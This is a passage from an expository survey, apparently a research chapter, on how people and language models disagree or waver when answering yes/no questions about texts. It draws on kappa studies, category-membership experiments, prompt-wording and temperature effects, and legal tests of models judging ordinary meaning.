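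That average combines many pairs that people agreed on with some that split the group. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the pairs and found that 324 had a share of yeses between 5% and 95%, which in a group of 30 means at least two dissenters. That is two thirds of the pairs, but McCloskey and Glucksberg had deliberately included many doubtful items. Agreement on questions about texts also depends on which texts are chosen. People will agree much more on "Does the input mention time?" when the texts are full of dates and clocks than when they are full of phrases like "when we were younger".

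Hampton also found that the typicality ratings predicted the share of yes answers well, with a correlation of 0.89. It is therefore fairly easy to tell in advance which items people will disagree about, at least for everyday nouns. The exceptions were often items whose appearance suggests one category and whose biology suggests another. Students were less likely to call a whale a fish, and more likely to call a tomato a fruit, than the typicality ratings predicted.

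### The same person a month later

McCloskey and Glucksberg asked their students the same questions again about a month later. The students changed 12% of their answers. For borderline items the rate was as high as 22%, according to the textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories*.

People could disagree with each other because each has a stable boundary in a different place, or because everyone wavers. Repeated testing can separate the two. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, retested students in Chicago after three to four weeks. For items in the middle of the typicality scale, about 35% of answers went against the majority. If 35% of people take the minority view of an item, the probability that two randomly chosen people disagree about it is

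$$2\times 0.35\times 0.65\approx 0.46.$$

The students changed only about 18% of their answers to these items. If they had all been choosing at random with those odds, they would have changed their answers as often as they disagreed with each other. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from lasting differences between people, but a person's answer function can also change. Even a scholar who writes the questions, answers them and interprets the results herself can't assume she will draw the boundary in the same place next month.

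Verheyen and colleagues studied how people's answers about category membership change over time. They asked 60 first-year psychology students in Leuven whether each of 132 items belonged to a given category, and asked them again about a month later. Three of the six categories were ordinary (fish, sports and tools), and three were improvised, such as things to rescue from a burning house. Most of the items were borderline. The students changed 16% of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19% for the improvised ones. Only eight items got the same answer from every student both times, and all eight were clear members of their categories, such as trout, tennis and hammer.

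One explanation is that a student's cutoff had moved. Someone who thinks that sports require physical effort may count hiking one month and decide the next that it isn't strenuous enough. The other explanation is that the student had changed criterion, from effort to competition, for example, which would favour chess over hiking. Verheyen and colleagues used a statistical model with room for both. In their model, the probability that person $p$ says yes to item $i$ is

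$$P(\text{yes})=F\big(\alpha_g(\beta_{ig}-\theta_p)\big),$$

where $F$ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half at zero. The value $\beta_{ig}$ is how well the item meets the criterion that group $g$ uses, $\theta_p$ is the person's own cutoff, and $\alpha_g$ sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the model to the new answers together with those of about 250 earlier participants per category, and it sorted people into two groups for each category. A student who moved from one group to the other had probably changed criterion.

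Of the students, 73% changed criteria in at least one category. The researchers say this probably overstates how common such changes are, because they chose categories for which earlier participants had used different criteria. But it shows that one person can switch between meanings without prompting. A change of criteria affects answers differently from a change of cutoff. If an answerer and a reader differ only in their cutoffs, the stricter one says yes only to inputs that the other also accepts, but if they use different criteria, each may say yes to inputs that the other rejects.

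### One word, several concepts

Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to count how many versions of a common concept a population holds (*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, 2023). They recruited 1,799 people in the United States online and gave each person one target, an animal or a politician. Someone whose target was "finch" might be asked whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each person judged 36 such pairs twice, and each time guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

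People repeated their own answer 88% of the time. The researchers used this figure to decide how much variation to put down to noise. They then grouped people with a clustering method that favours few groups but adds another when the answers differ too much for noise to explain. In the model, people in the same group share a probability $p$ of choosing one of the two options in a comparison, and $p$ follows a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. Two answers drawn with the same $p$ then match with probability

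$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1},$$

and setting $\alpha=0.16$ makes this 0.88. The method found 5 to 13 groups per animal and 9 to 19 per politician. The team also borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed, and concluded that at least ten to thirty variants exist even for common nouns. Depending on the animal, the chance that two random people belonged to the same group was between 14% and 70%.

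Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, and that two people were therefore as likely to disagree as to agree. But the paper's agreement figures can't simply be the share of matching answers, because they go as low as 33% for individual concepts. With only two options, about half of all pairs of people must agree even if the group splits evenly, and any other split produces more agreement. The clusters are better evidence, though their number depends on the comparisons people were asked to make and on the assumed level of noise.

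In a second experiment, which is closer to labelling dimensions with questions, one thousand people answered yes/no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" When asked again, they gave the same answer 86% of the time. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful. The paper attributes such splits to differences in people's concepts of a seal, but acknowledges that people may instead mean different things by the adjective. Either explanation creates the same problem for anyone who uses the question as a label, since people answer it differently.

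People's guesses about how many others would agree with them may be the most important result. Over most of the range of actual agreement, people guessed about two thirds. Even those whose answer almost nobody shared usually believed they were in the majority. The guesses did rise for comparisons on which nearly everyone agreed, and their rank correlation with actual agreement was 0.45, but they were little help in predicting disagreement.

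If Marti and colleagues' result carries over to question-labelled dimensions, a reader who interprets one by picturing sentences that would get a yes will think most people would picture the same sentences, even if they wouldn't. The person who writes a question about sensory experience is likely to make the same mistake, and so may see no need to define "sensory". In conversation, a puzzled reply can expose the difference. Someone reading a list of questions and weights gets no such reply, so they have to look at actual inputs and the answers they received.

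### Questions about texts

People may find it easier or harder to judge whether a text has some property than to judge whether bookends are furniture. *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (Peled-Cohen, Zadok et al., 2025) provides one of the closer human comparisons for systems like QA-Emb. It uses 514 transcripts in which healthy people and people with cognitive impairment describe a drawing of a domestic scene, a common clinical test. The researchers worked with a neurologist and a neuropsychologist to write 38 yes/no questions about the descriptions. Some are nearly factual, such as whether the speaker mentions the boy. Others are less so, such as whether the speaker uses a rich vocabulary or expresses irritability.

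Three people independently answered all 38 questions for ten descriptions, giving 380 answers each. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.557. Kappa corrects for the matches that people would get by chance. If $P_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' version handles more. If yes and no were equally common, a kappa of 0.557 would mean that two annotators gave the same answer about 78% of the time.

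The authors call this agreement solid, and it is respectable for questions of this kind. But a single figure for 38 questions doesn't show which ones the annotators disagreed on. If nearly every speaker mentions the boy and hardly any expresses irritability, annotators will almost always agree on those two questions. The overall kappa could then be high even if they answered the vocabulary question almost at random. Ten descriptions are also too few to give a reliable figure for each question.

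The team then tested whether a language model could replace an annotator. The test sets aside one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining annotators. GPT-4o had a 90% chance of doing at least as well as a person, compared with 83% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 70% for Llama 3.1. They therefore had GPT-4o answer every question for all 514 descriptions, which produced 19,532 answers. This is a sensible way to justify using a model, but the standard depends on how much the annotators agree. Where they disagree, a model can do as well as any of them and still differ from a given reader in many cases.

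In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) studied messages to a chatbot that mean more than they literally say. Annotators decided whether a message was mainly a request for information, a request for guidance or an expression of feeling. For example, "I don't know how to start this assignment" is an indirect request for guidance, and "That was surprisingly fun" expresses a feeling. The rubric lists typical cues for each label and conditions that rule it out.

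With 51 annotators and 30 prompts, kappa was 0.414. At that level, two people would choose the same label about 61% of the time if the three labels were equally common. Agreement on individual prompts ranged from 0.43 to 1.00, so the overall figure doesn't describe the easy prompts or the hard ones. The rubric may have helped, but its instruction to reject a label if the user "mainly" wants something else is itself vague. Someone who writes "I've been staring at this form for an hour" could be asking for help, complaining, or quite possibly both. The researchers also wrote these messages to illustrate the three labels, and real messages may be less clear.

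### Carelessness, missing knowledge and indeterminacy

People can disagree because someone wasn't paying attention, because someone lacks a relevant fact, or because the facts and the meaning of the words do not determine the answer. Only the last is a limit on the question itself. More careful or better-informed annotators can address the first two.

Carelessness should affect clear cases as well as doubtful ones. For example, a student who ticks boxes at random will sometimes deny that a hammer is a tool. Repeating the questions therefore helps to detect carelessness, provided the list includes some clear cases. In the experiments by McCloskey and Glucksberg and by Verheyen and colleagues, people answered consistently about clear members of a category but changed their answers about borderline items, a pattern that random slips would not produce.

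Hampton and colleagues also tried making people take more care. They had 40 new students explain each task aloud and spend a minute considering how to approach it. The recordings showed that the students understood the task and took it seriously, but disagreement didn't fall. Disagreement was 21% when the classification was meant for technical purposes, such as tax rules, compared with 18% among the students who had worked silently.

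Missing knowledge is harder to detect just by repeating a question. Someone who wrongly believes that a shark is not a fish will say so both times, while someone who has no idea may guess differently each time. In *The Rumsfeld Effect*, Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) found a way to separate ignorance from indeterminacy. They gave 32 students the same list of statements twice, a week apart. Half of the students could answer only true or false. The others were to choose true or false only if they were completely sure, and otherwise to say they were unsure.

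For general knowledge, the option to answer "unsure" raised consistency from 82% to 90%. People who know that they lack a fact can say so both times. For category membership, the option made almost no difference (82% in one group and 81% in the other). The researchers had predicted this. If people compare an item with a cutoff, the "unsure" option replaces one cutoff with two, and deciding what is clearly a fruit is no easier than deciding what is a fruit. Each group had only 16 students, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the result fits the earlier point that there is no sharp line where the doubtful cases begin.

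The students' changing certainty also bears on the dispute about the captain and the ferry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that people who learn that a case is borderline should lose confidence in their answer. But these students were sometimes certain about an item one week and not the next, so they didn't reliably recognise borderline cases. This is closer to Shapiro's picture of speakers who answer borderline cases either way, though it doesn't show that they are entitled to do so.

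Some apparent indeterminacy might come from missing context. In their first experiment, Hampton and colleagues gave some students a purpose for each classification, such as monitoring countries' ecological performance for a government agency or organising an internet news group, and gave others none. The share of answers against the majority was 18.6% without a purpose, and 17.1% and 18.0% with the two kinds of purpose. The difference was not statistically significant. Tools were the clearest exception. Students who imagined a department store's database disagreed less about them and were more consistent, perhaps because they could picture where the store would put each item. Stating why someone wants the answer may therefore not help much with questions about categories, although context clearly matters for words like "recent", whose time scale depends on the event.

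Experts can settle disagreements that come from missing facts. Hampton let 20 students mark items as "only technically" in a category or "technically" outside it. Some students gave sharks, stingrays and seahorses the first label, and others gave them the second. A zoologist could tell them that all three are fish, but expertise can't establish whether a rug is furniture. If informed people agree where others don't, the disagreement probably came from missing knowledge. That is likely why non-experts in a study by Peled-Cohen and colleagues reached a kappa of only 0.28 when guessing from a transcript whether the speaker had dementia, though each speaker had a clinical diagnosis.

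However, experts do not always agree. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh describe a 1997 study by Medin and colleagues in which taxonomists, landscape gardeners and park maintenance staff sorted trees by similarity. Each profession relied on features that mattered to its own work and that the others ignored, a difference that a study of only one profession would have missed. Expertise removed one source of disagreement but added another, because each group had good reasons for its own criterion.

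Asking annotators for their reasons can reveal such differences. If one person says chess isn't a sport because it takes no physical effort, and another says it is because people compete, they are using different criteria. If both mention effort but disagree about hiking, they probably have different cutoffs. A reason based on a factual error suggests missing knowledge, and an annotator who can give no relevant reason may not have read the text. But people don't always know why they answered as they did. Many of the students in Chicago said they relied partly on gut feeling. Peled-Cohen and colleagues asked their non-experts which cues had influenced their judgements of dementia, and the cues the non-experts named did not match the pattern of their decisions.

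## How different language models answer the same question

Two language models may draw the line between yes and no in different places, so replacing one with the other can change what a dimension records while its label stays the same.

### "Is the input about math research?"

Benara and colleagues tested how accurately language models answer yes/no questions, using 54 datasets with known answers. They tested Mistral-7B (2023), LLaMA-3 8B (2024), and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from January 2024. The models did fairly well on average. But on "Is the input about math research?" they scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing, because they also answered yes for most texts from fields such as chemistry. The researchers point out that these texts usually contained numbers, mathematical notation and statistical analysis.

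For *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning* (2021), Zhong, Lee and colleagues collected existing datasets and wrote questions to match their labels. One dataset sorts the abstracts of research papers into physics, maths, computer science and statistics. A person sorting the abstracts can choose the best fit among the four fields, but a model that gets only the question about maths has no information about the other three. One abstract labelled as maths concerns a version of the heat equation with random disturbances, and a different person could easily have labelled it as physics or statistics.

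Whether a model's yes was wrong depends on the abstract. If a chemist reports reaction rates with a table and a significance test, hardly anyone would call that math research, so a yes is an error. If a statistician proves a theorem about estimators, many people would say yes, and the answer key has a no only because of how the paper was filed. The accuracy score counts a yes as a mistake in both cases. Someone would have to read the abstracts that the models accepted to find out how many mistakes of each kind there were.

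*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) notes that agreement with reference labels measures conformity to a working definition and doesn't establish that the definition is sound. Here there is barely a definition to conform to. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) gives the example of a student who has a model label news articles as protest, yes or no. The student's only definition is the word "protest", so the model has to fill in the rest from its training. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, warn that this learned notion may determine the label even when the prompt contains a definition. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), which introduced the 54 datasets, acknowledges that there is no canonical way to interpret a hypothesis written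 in ordinary language.

### Seven models and two experts

The models tended to err in the same direction on the maths question. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) reports much less agreement among seven models asked about 567 ethnographic descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The descriptions are typically about 650 words long. The models were Llama 3.2 3B (2024) and six from 2025: Qwen 3 4B, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-5 Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Perplexity Sonar.

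Two experts independently coded each text for six features, all forms of synchronised behaviour, and then settled their differences. People and models used the same one-sentence definitions. Synchronous singing, for example, meant that at least two people sang the same melody and rhythm in unison. The table gives Cohen's kappa for pairs of people and pairs of models.

| Synchronous behaviour | Two people | Two models (average) |
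|---|---|---|
| Singing | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Dancing | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Praying | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Chanting | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Marching | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Other movement | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.23 |

The models were also more accurate on the features that people agreed about. Goodall and colleagues measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's yes answers that were right with the share of true cases it found. This score had a correlation of 0.61 with the people's kappa, and they conclude that human agreement sets an approximate ceiling on accuracy. The correlation is a rough estimate because it is based on only six features, but *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Five people labelled each turn of a set of conversations, and a model's judgements matched the most common human label better when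 more of the five agreed.

For singing, most of the disagreement between models must come from mistakes rather than from borderline cases. People nearly always agreed about what counted as singing, so the definition was clear enough, yet the average pair of models had an agreement of only 0.27 and the best pair 0.71.

Two of the models account for much of the low agreement. Llama 3.2 answered yes in nearly every case, so its agreement with the other models was close to zero. Perplexity Sonar's prompt contained the ritual's name, the culture and the bibliographic details but not the texts, so it had to search the web for the rest. At least one of these two models is in 11 of the 21 pairs. The other ten pairs have an average agreement of 0.42, still below the 0.57 for people, although the two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS and GPT-5 Nano, reached 0.60 with each other.

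People and models also tended to make opposite errors. Goodall and colleagues report that people recorded a feature in 4% of the cases where it was absent and missed it in 51% of the cases where it was present. The 51% is hard to reconcile with their agreement figures. If at least one of the two experts had spotted every feature in the final coding, the experts' average miss rate could not have been much above 25%. Still, the experts seem to have been cautious, while most of the models answered yes too readily. For example, an ethnographer may write that the men danced until dawn without mentioning whether they kept in step. An expert who wants this stated will answer no, while a model may answer yes because people who dance together often keep in step.

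Only some of the models shared this bias. With the basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 74% of the features in the experts' final coding, averaged over the six, but only 44% of its yes answers were right. DeepSeek V3.1 found 26%, and 62% of its yes answers were right. *XYBench* (2026) describes a similar difference in a test of whether a reply identifies a user's misconception. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini (both 2025) answered yes more readily than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

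Accuracy scores can hide such differences. For synchronised movement other than marching and dancing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano had nearly the same F1 score, 0.44 and 0.46. But Claude answered yes about 2.4 times as often as the experts did in their final coding, and GPT-5 Nano only about 1.2 times as often. Replacing Claude with GPT-5 Nano would leave accuracy almost unchanged but remove about half of the 1s in the column, and the column's label would give no sign of the change.

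### Yes, no or unknown

Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer, which a strict yes/no format hides. In *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a version of Twenty Questions in which one model tries to identify the central idea of a research paper. A second model reads the full paper and replies yes, no or unknown. To choose the second model, they put 9,774 questions to GPT-OSS-120B (2025), Gemma-4-31B (2026) and Qwen3.6-35B (2026), with the same instructions and papers for all three.

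Each pair of models gave opposite answers, one yes and the other no, to between 6.5% and 10.8% of the questions. Agreement between models, measured by kappa, was between 0.59 and 0.66. In most disagreements, one model answered "unknown". Gemma gave that answer 24% of the time and Qwen 6%.

Three people also labelled 795 of the questions. When most of the labellers chose yes or no, the models agreed with that majority between 92% and 96% of the time. When most chose "unknown", Gemma agreed 85% of the time, GPT-OSS 54% and Qwen 24%, because Qwen usually answered yes or no. The models seem to differ more in how much support they need from the text before they commit to an answer than in what they take a question to mean. The amount of support is also a matter of degree. Hampton, Aina and colleagues argued that an "unsure" option gives people two cutoffs to place instead of one, and these three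 models placed them differently.

An "unknown" in this game often means that the paper lacks the information, rather than that the question is vague. QA-Emb's prompts allow only yes or no, so a model must choose one in both cases. For example, QA-Emb's prompt includes the fragment "he takes too long in there getting the pans from". "Unknown" would be a sensible answer to whether the fragment mentions a specific location, since "in there" refers to a place that it doesn't identify. But the embedding needs a 0 or a 1, and which one it gets may depend on the model.

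### Models that agree with each other but not with people

Other questions produce the opposite pattern. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) wanted passages from old books, each dominated by a single emotion. They asked Llama 3.3 70B (2024), Gemma 3 27B (2025) and Qwen 3 32B (2025) whether each passage primarily expressed a given emotion. Three people judged a sample of 150 passages per emotion to check the models' answers.

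All three models gave the same answer for 85.2% of the passages, while all three people did so for 62.6%. But the models' majority answer matched the people's for only 58.1% of the passages, compared with the 50% expected if both groups had answered by tossing coins.

The sampling inflated the models' overall unanimity of 85.2%, because half of the sample consisted of passages that all three models had already accepted. Unanimity in the other half must have been about 70%, which is still higher than the people's figure for the whole sample, but by much less.

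For sadness, the people were unanimous on 81% of the passages and the models on 79%, so each group had a fairly stable idea of what counts as sad. Yet the two groups' majority answers matched on only 53% of the passages, perhaps because one group was stricter than the other. For sarcasm, the people had no common standard. They were unanimous on 24.7% of the passages, about the rate expected if three people answered yes or no at random, while the models were unanimous on 94%. In an embedding, the models' answers would become a "sarcastic" column of 0s and 1s, with almost no sign that a reader might disagree.

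Some of the gap may come from the wording. The models had to say what the passage "primarily" expressed. The people were also supposed to judge the dominant tone, but the question above their yes and no buttons was "Does this passage express fear?" The example shown with it describes a steamboat as a river demon breathing black smoke while a crowd watches from the bank. The crowd may well be frightened, but the narrator isn't, so someone could answer yes or no depending on whose fear they think the question is about.

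### Why the two studies differ

Part of the apparent conflict between the ritual study and the emotion study comes from how they measured agreement. The ritual study used kappa for pairs, while the emotion study counted how often all three respondents gave the same answer. If yes and no were equally common in the emotion study, its figures would correspond to a kappa of about 0.80 between two models, 0.50 between two people, and 0.16 between the models' majority answer and the people's. The people would then have agreed with each other about as well as in the ritual study, and the main difference would be in the models.

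The emotion study used three models of similar size, with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The ritual study included two smaller models, with 3 and 4 billion, and one that was not given the texts. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than most pairs did. The texts also differed. Reichman and colleagues used a classifier to find short passages in which one emotion stood out, so the passages probably contained strong cues. Goodall and colleagues used long ethnographic descriptions, where the evidence for a feature might be one ambiguous phrase among hundreds of words. They found that longer texts led the models to report more features that were not there.

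Therefore, neither the low agreement among models in the ritual study nor the high agreement in the emotion study holds for language models in general. To learn how much a dimension depends on the model, researchers have to test that dimension's question on the kind of text they are studying.

### What changes with the models of 2026

Recent models agree almost perfectly when a question is nearly factual. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (both 2026) judged whether pieces of model output contained explicit reasoning, and they agreed on 97.3% of 572,645 pieces. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) asked whether a model's reasoning mentioned a given concept. Claude Opus 5 (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (2026) all gave the same answer 94.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. These questions are similar in form to "Does the input mention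 time?", although what counts as mentioning time can be less clear.

Older and newer models can agree closely when they answer the same question. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), seven models, from GPT-4o (2024) to Gemini 3.6 Flash (2026), sorted descriptions of laboratory tests into technical categories. Every pair of models had a kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) above 0.9. On a second, smaller set of descriptions, the models agreed less, and their disagreements clustered in two of the categories, much as people's disagreements cluster on borderline items.

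Strong models still disagree on questions that call for interpretation. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) had GPT-5.1 (2025), a Claude model and a Gemini model rate 6,858 quotations on a seven-step scale of how realist their stance was. The models shared a carefully developed prompt, but their kappa was 0.58. In *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.5 (both 2026), classified the type of argument in governance debates with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.55. Their answers varied more between models than between runs of the same model. These kappa values are close to what people achieve on questions about texts, so better models have not removed the problem for interpretive questions.

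Larger or newer models do not always agree more closely with people's judgments. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compared several models with a human consensus on whether a piece of reasoning acknowledged a particular factor. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from early 2025, matched the consensus better than GPT-5.2-pro, from the end of that year.

The most direct evidence on how agreement changes as models improve comes from a task other than answering questions, choosing the important sentences in a document. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models from 2024 to 2026 rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance. Readers had already highlighted sentences in these documents for their own purposes. When each reader or model picked 14 sentences from a typical document of 70, two readers agreed on about four, while GPT-5.4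 and Claude Opus 5 (both 2026) agreed on about nine.

Some overlap is inevitable, because both readers and models favour sentences of certain lengths in certain positions. After subtracting it, Nakayashiki and Watanabe got these scores, where 0 means no agreement beyond that overlap:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two readers | 0.040 |
| Two small models | 0.041 |
| Two models from 2024 | 0.056 |
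| Two models from 2026 | 0.178 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| A model from 2024 and a reader | 0.013 |
| A model from 2026 and a reader | 0.037 |

Small models agreed with each other no more than readers did, while the strongest models agreed with each other far more. This supports the idea that the ritual and emotion studies conflict partly because they used different mixes of models. The newer models also agreed more with readers, reaching the level at which readers agree with each other, but no model reliably exceeded it.

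The comparison isn't entirely fair to the readers, because every model had the same instructions and the readers had none. The researchers also kept each model's top choices but only a random selection of each reader's highlights. When they treated the models the same way as the readers, the agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122, still three times the readers' figure. They couldn't separate the effects of a model's age and size. There is no correct answer to which sentences are important, so the result may not carry over to a yes/no question with a clear core of meaning.

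### Why a second model is not a second reader

A researcher who worries about a dimension can have a second model answer its question. If the answers match, the dimension doesn't depend on the peculiarities of the first model. But a match doesn't establish a shared reading, because two models can have nearly the same answer function while most people have a different one. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may well acquire the same habits. *Lumen-bench* (2026) reports that three models from three companies, o4-mini (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and Claude Opus 4.7 (2026), all agreed on 91.1% of cases, but warns that they could still be making the same errors.

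Language models that agree only weakly with each other can agree even less with people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), judged whether an argument would change someone's belief. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55, and agreement between models and people was substantially lower.

Agreement among models is still somewhat useful for judging individual cases. When Reichman and colleagues looked only at passages on which all three models agreed, the match with the human majority rose from 58.1% to 65.8%. The models' answer still differed from the majority's on about a third of these passages. Finding out whether people interpret a dimension the same way requires answers from more than one person like its intended readers, because on a question like the one about sarcasm, a model's answers could match one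 reader's perfectly and still often differ from another's.

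## How one model's answers change with wording and repetition

A single model can also give inconsistent answers. Self-inconsistency means that one answerer's answers about the same text change when only the wording, the order or the run changes.

### Why a small change can reverse an answer

Before a language model writes a word, it computes a score for every word that could come next. For a yes/no question, what matters is the gap $s$ between the scores of "yes" and "no". If we ignore all other words, the probability of a yes is

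$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each word with the probability it computed. As the temperature approaches 0, it always picks the word with the higher score.

As an invented example, suppose the question is "Does the input mention time?", and the gap is 4 for "It was 10:30 at night" but only 0.2 for "We were younger then". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of a yes are 98% and 55%. If changing "mention" to "refer to" lowers both gaps by 0.5, the probabilities fall to 97% and 43%. At a temperature of 0, the first answer is still yes, but the second changes to no. A change in wording reverses an answer only if it moves the gap past zero, which takes a much smaller shift when the gap is small.

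Repeating a question has a similar effect. If the probability of a yes is $p$, two independent answers to the same question differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is about 4% for the first fragment and 50% for the second. A lower temperature makes the answers more consistent without making the case clearer. At 0.1, the probability of a yes for "We were younger then" rises from 55% to 88%. A model may therefore give the same answer every time even though yes and no were almost equally likely before the temperature was lowered.

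A model can give different answers to the same question even at a temperature of 0. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 at this setting on 500 hard questions based on real court cases, each about which of two parties should win. The models sometimes chose a different party when given exactly the same question again. One likely cause is that providers process many users' requests together, and tiny rounding errors can depend on which requests share a batch. These errors can change which word the model picks when two words have nearly equal scores.

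Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning usually settles the answer, so the final gap between yes and no is large. But another run may produce different reasoning and the opposite answer, with an equally large gap. For these models, repeating the whole process gives a better estimate of $p$ than the score of the last word does.

### What can move the gap

A paraphrase can shift the gap because the new words mean something slightly different, or because the model learned different associations for them. Formatting can shift it too, since capital letters, spaces and line breaks change the sequence of text fragments the model processes. The order of options matters if a model tends to favour the first option or the letter A.

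Asking a question and its negation can expose a model's general preference for one answer. Let the gap be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", $c$ the part of the gap that comes from the text, and $b$ a constant preference for "yes". The gap for "Does the input mention time?" is $c+b$. If the model handles the negation correctly, the gap for "Does the input fail to mention time?" is $-c+b$. With $c=0.3$ and $b=0.5$, the gaps are 0.8 and 0.2, so the model contradicts itself by answering yes to both questions. Taking half the difference between the gaps can cancel out the preference, which here leaves $c=0.3$. This works less well if the model misunderstands negation, as many models have.

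Other questions in the same prompt can influence an answer because the model reads them, and any answers it has already given, as part of the text. Goodall and colleagues compared asking about one ritual feature at a time with asking about a whole category at once. For most models, asking about the whole category raised the F1 score by 0.02 to 0.07, though the small Llama model often failed to give valid answers in this format. Such a small net gain could result from many answers changing, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. When a whole list of questions shares one prompt, adding a question may therefore change the values of existing dimensions. QA-Emb avoids this by asking each question separately.

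Finally, a provider can replace a model without changing its name. A dated version name, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", shows which model produced the answers, but researchers can repeat the work only while the provider keeps that version available.

### Models as judges of ordinary meaning

The most detailed evidence on yes/no questions about word meaning comes from law. American judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking how ordinary speakers would understand it. Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT in an insurance dispute over whether "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline. He argued that models can usefully predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from a wide range of text, from novels to comment threads.

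In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), first released as "Not ready for the bench", Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested this idea on 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. Each scenario describes a loss and quotes the relevant part of the policy. They asked 15 models whether the policyholder was covered, wording the question in nine ways. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", negated the question, offered lettered options, or asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Most of the models were open ones with up to 70 billion parameters, and the strongest was GPT-4.

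All nine wordings led to the same conclusion in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario (15 models and 138 scenarios). Some of the wordings are hard for people too, such as asking whether you disagree that John is not covered, so the result is less bad than it sounds. Answers to "do you disagree that John is covered?" went against the majority of the model's own answers 61% of the time, compared with 9% for the plain yes/no question and 13% for "no or yes". GPT-4 reached the same conclusion on at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios.

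Awkward wording explains only some of the disagreement. Even without the four versions that most often went against the majority, the remaining five all agreed in only a third of the combinations. On the plain question, three of the 15 models gave the same answer for all 138 scenarios, which makes them useless as answerers however consistent they look.

The researchers also had answers from over 1,300 people, about 30 per scenario, and GPT-4 matched those answers best. Its probabilities on the plain question explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought the loss was covered. With a cutoff fitted to the human answers, it predicted the majority view 83% of the time, while always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time.

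In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured saying she was covered, but only 17% of people agreed. The prompt had told the model to consider how people understand "internal source", and a bathtub is arguably one. People may have noticed that paint isn't water. Because GPT-4 favoured one answer so strongly, repeating the question with the same wording would have produced the same disagreement.

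According to Purushothama and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and two of the original team found that GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes in wording when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still did not match people's well.

Kruse (2026) is more optimistic. He had GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in an earlier survey about what counts as a vehicle, and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real distributions of answers. He proposes an "Ordinary Meaning Bot" with a locked prompt, so that nobody can try different wordings until they get the answer they want. Locking the prompt would prevent that abuse, but the answers would still depend on the prompt chosen, and users couldn't see how another prompt would change them. Finding no significant difference for one word also doesn't show that the method works for others.

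*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) distinguishes whether a model gives consistent results from whether those results measure ordinary meaning. Locking the prompt helps only with consistency. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that asking a model for the ordinary meaning assumes there is a single correct one. If competent speakers are divided over whether a trampoline counts as landscaping, a model that consistently answers yes does not inform the court of that disagreement.

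### Correct definitions, wrong applications

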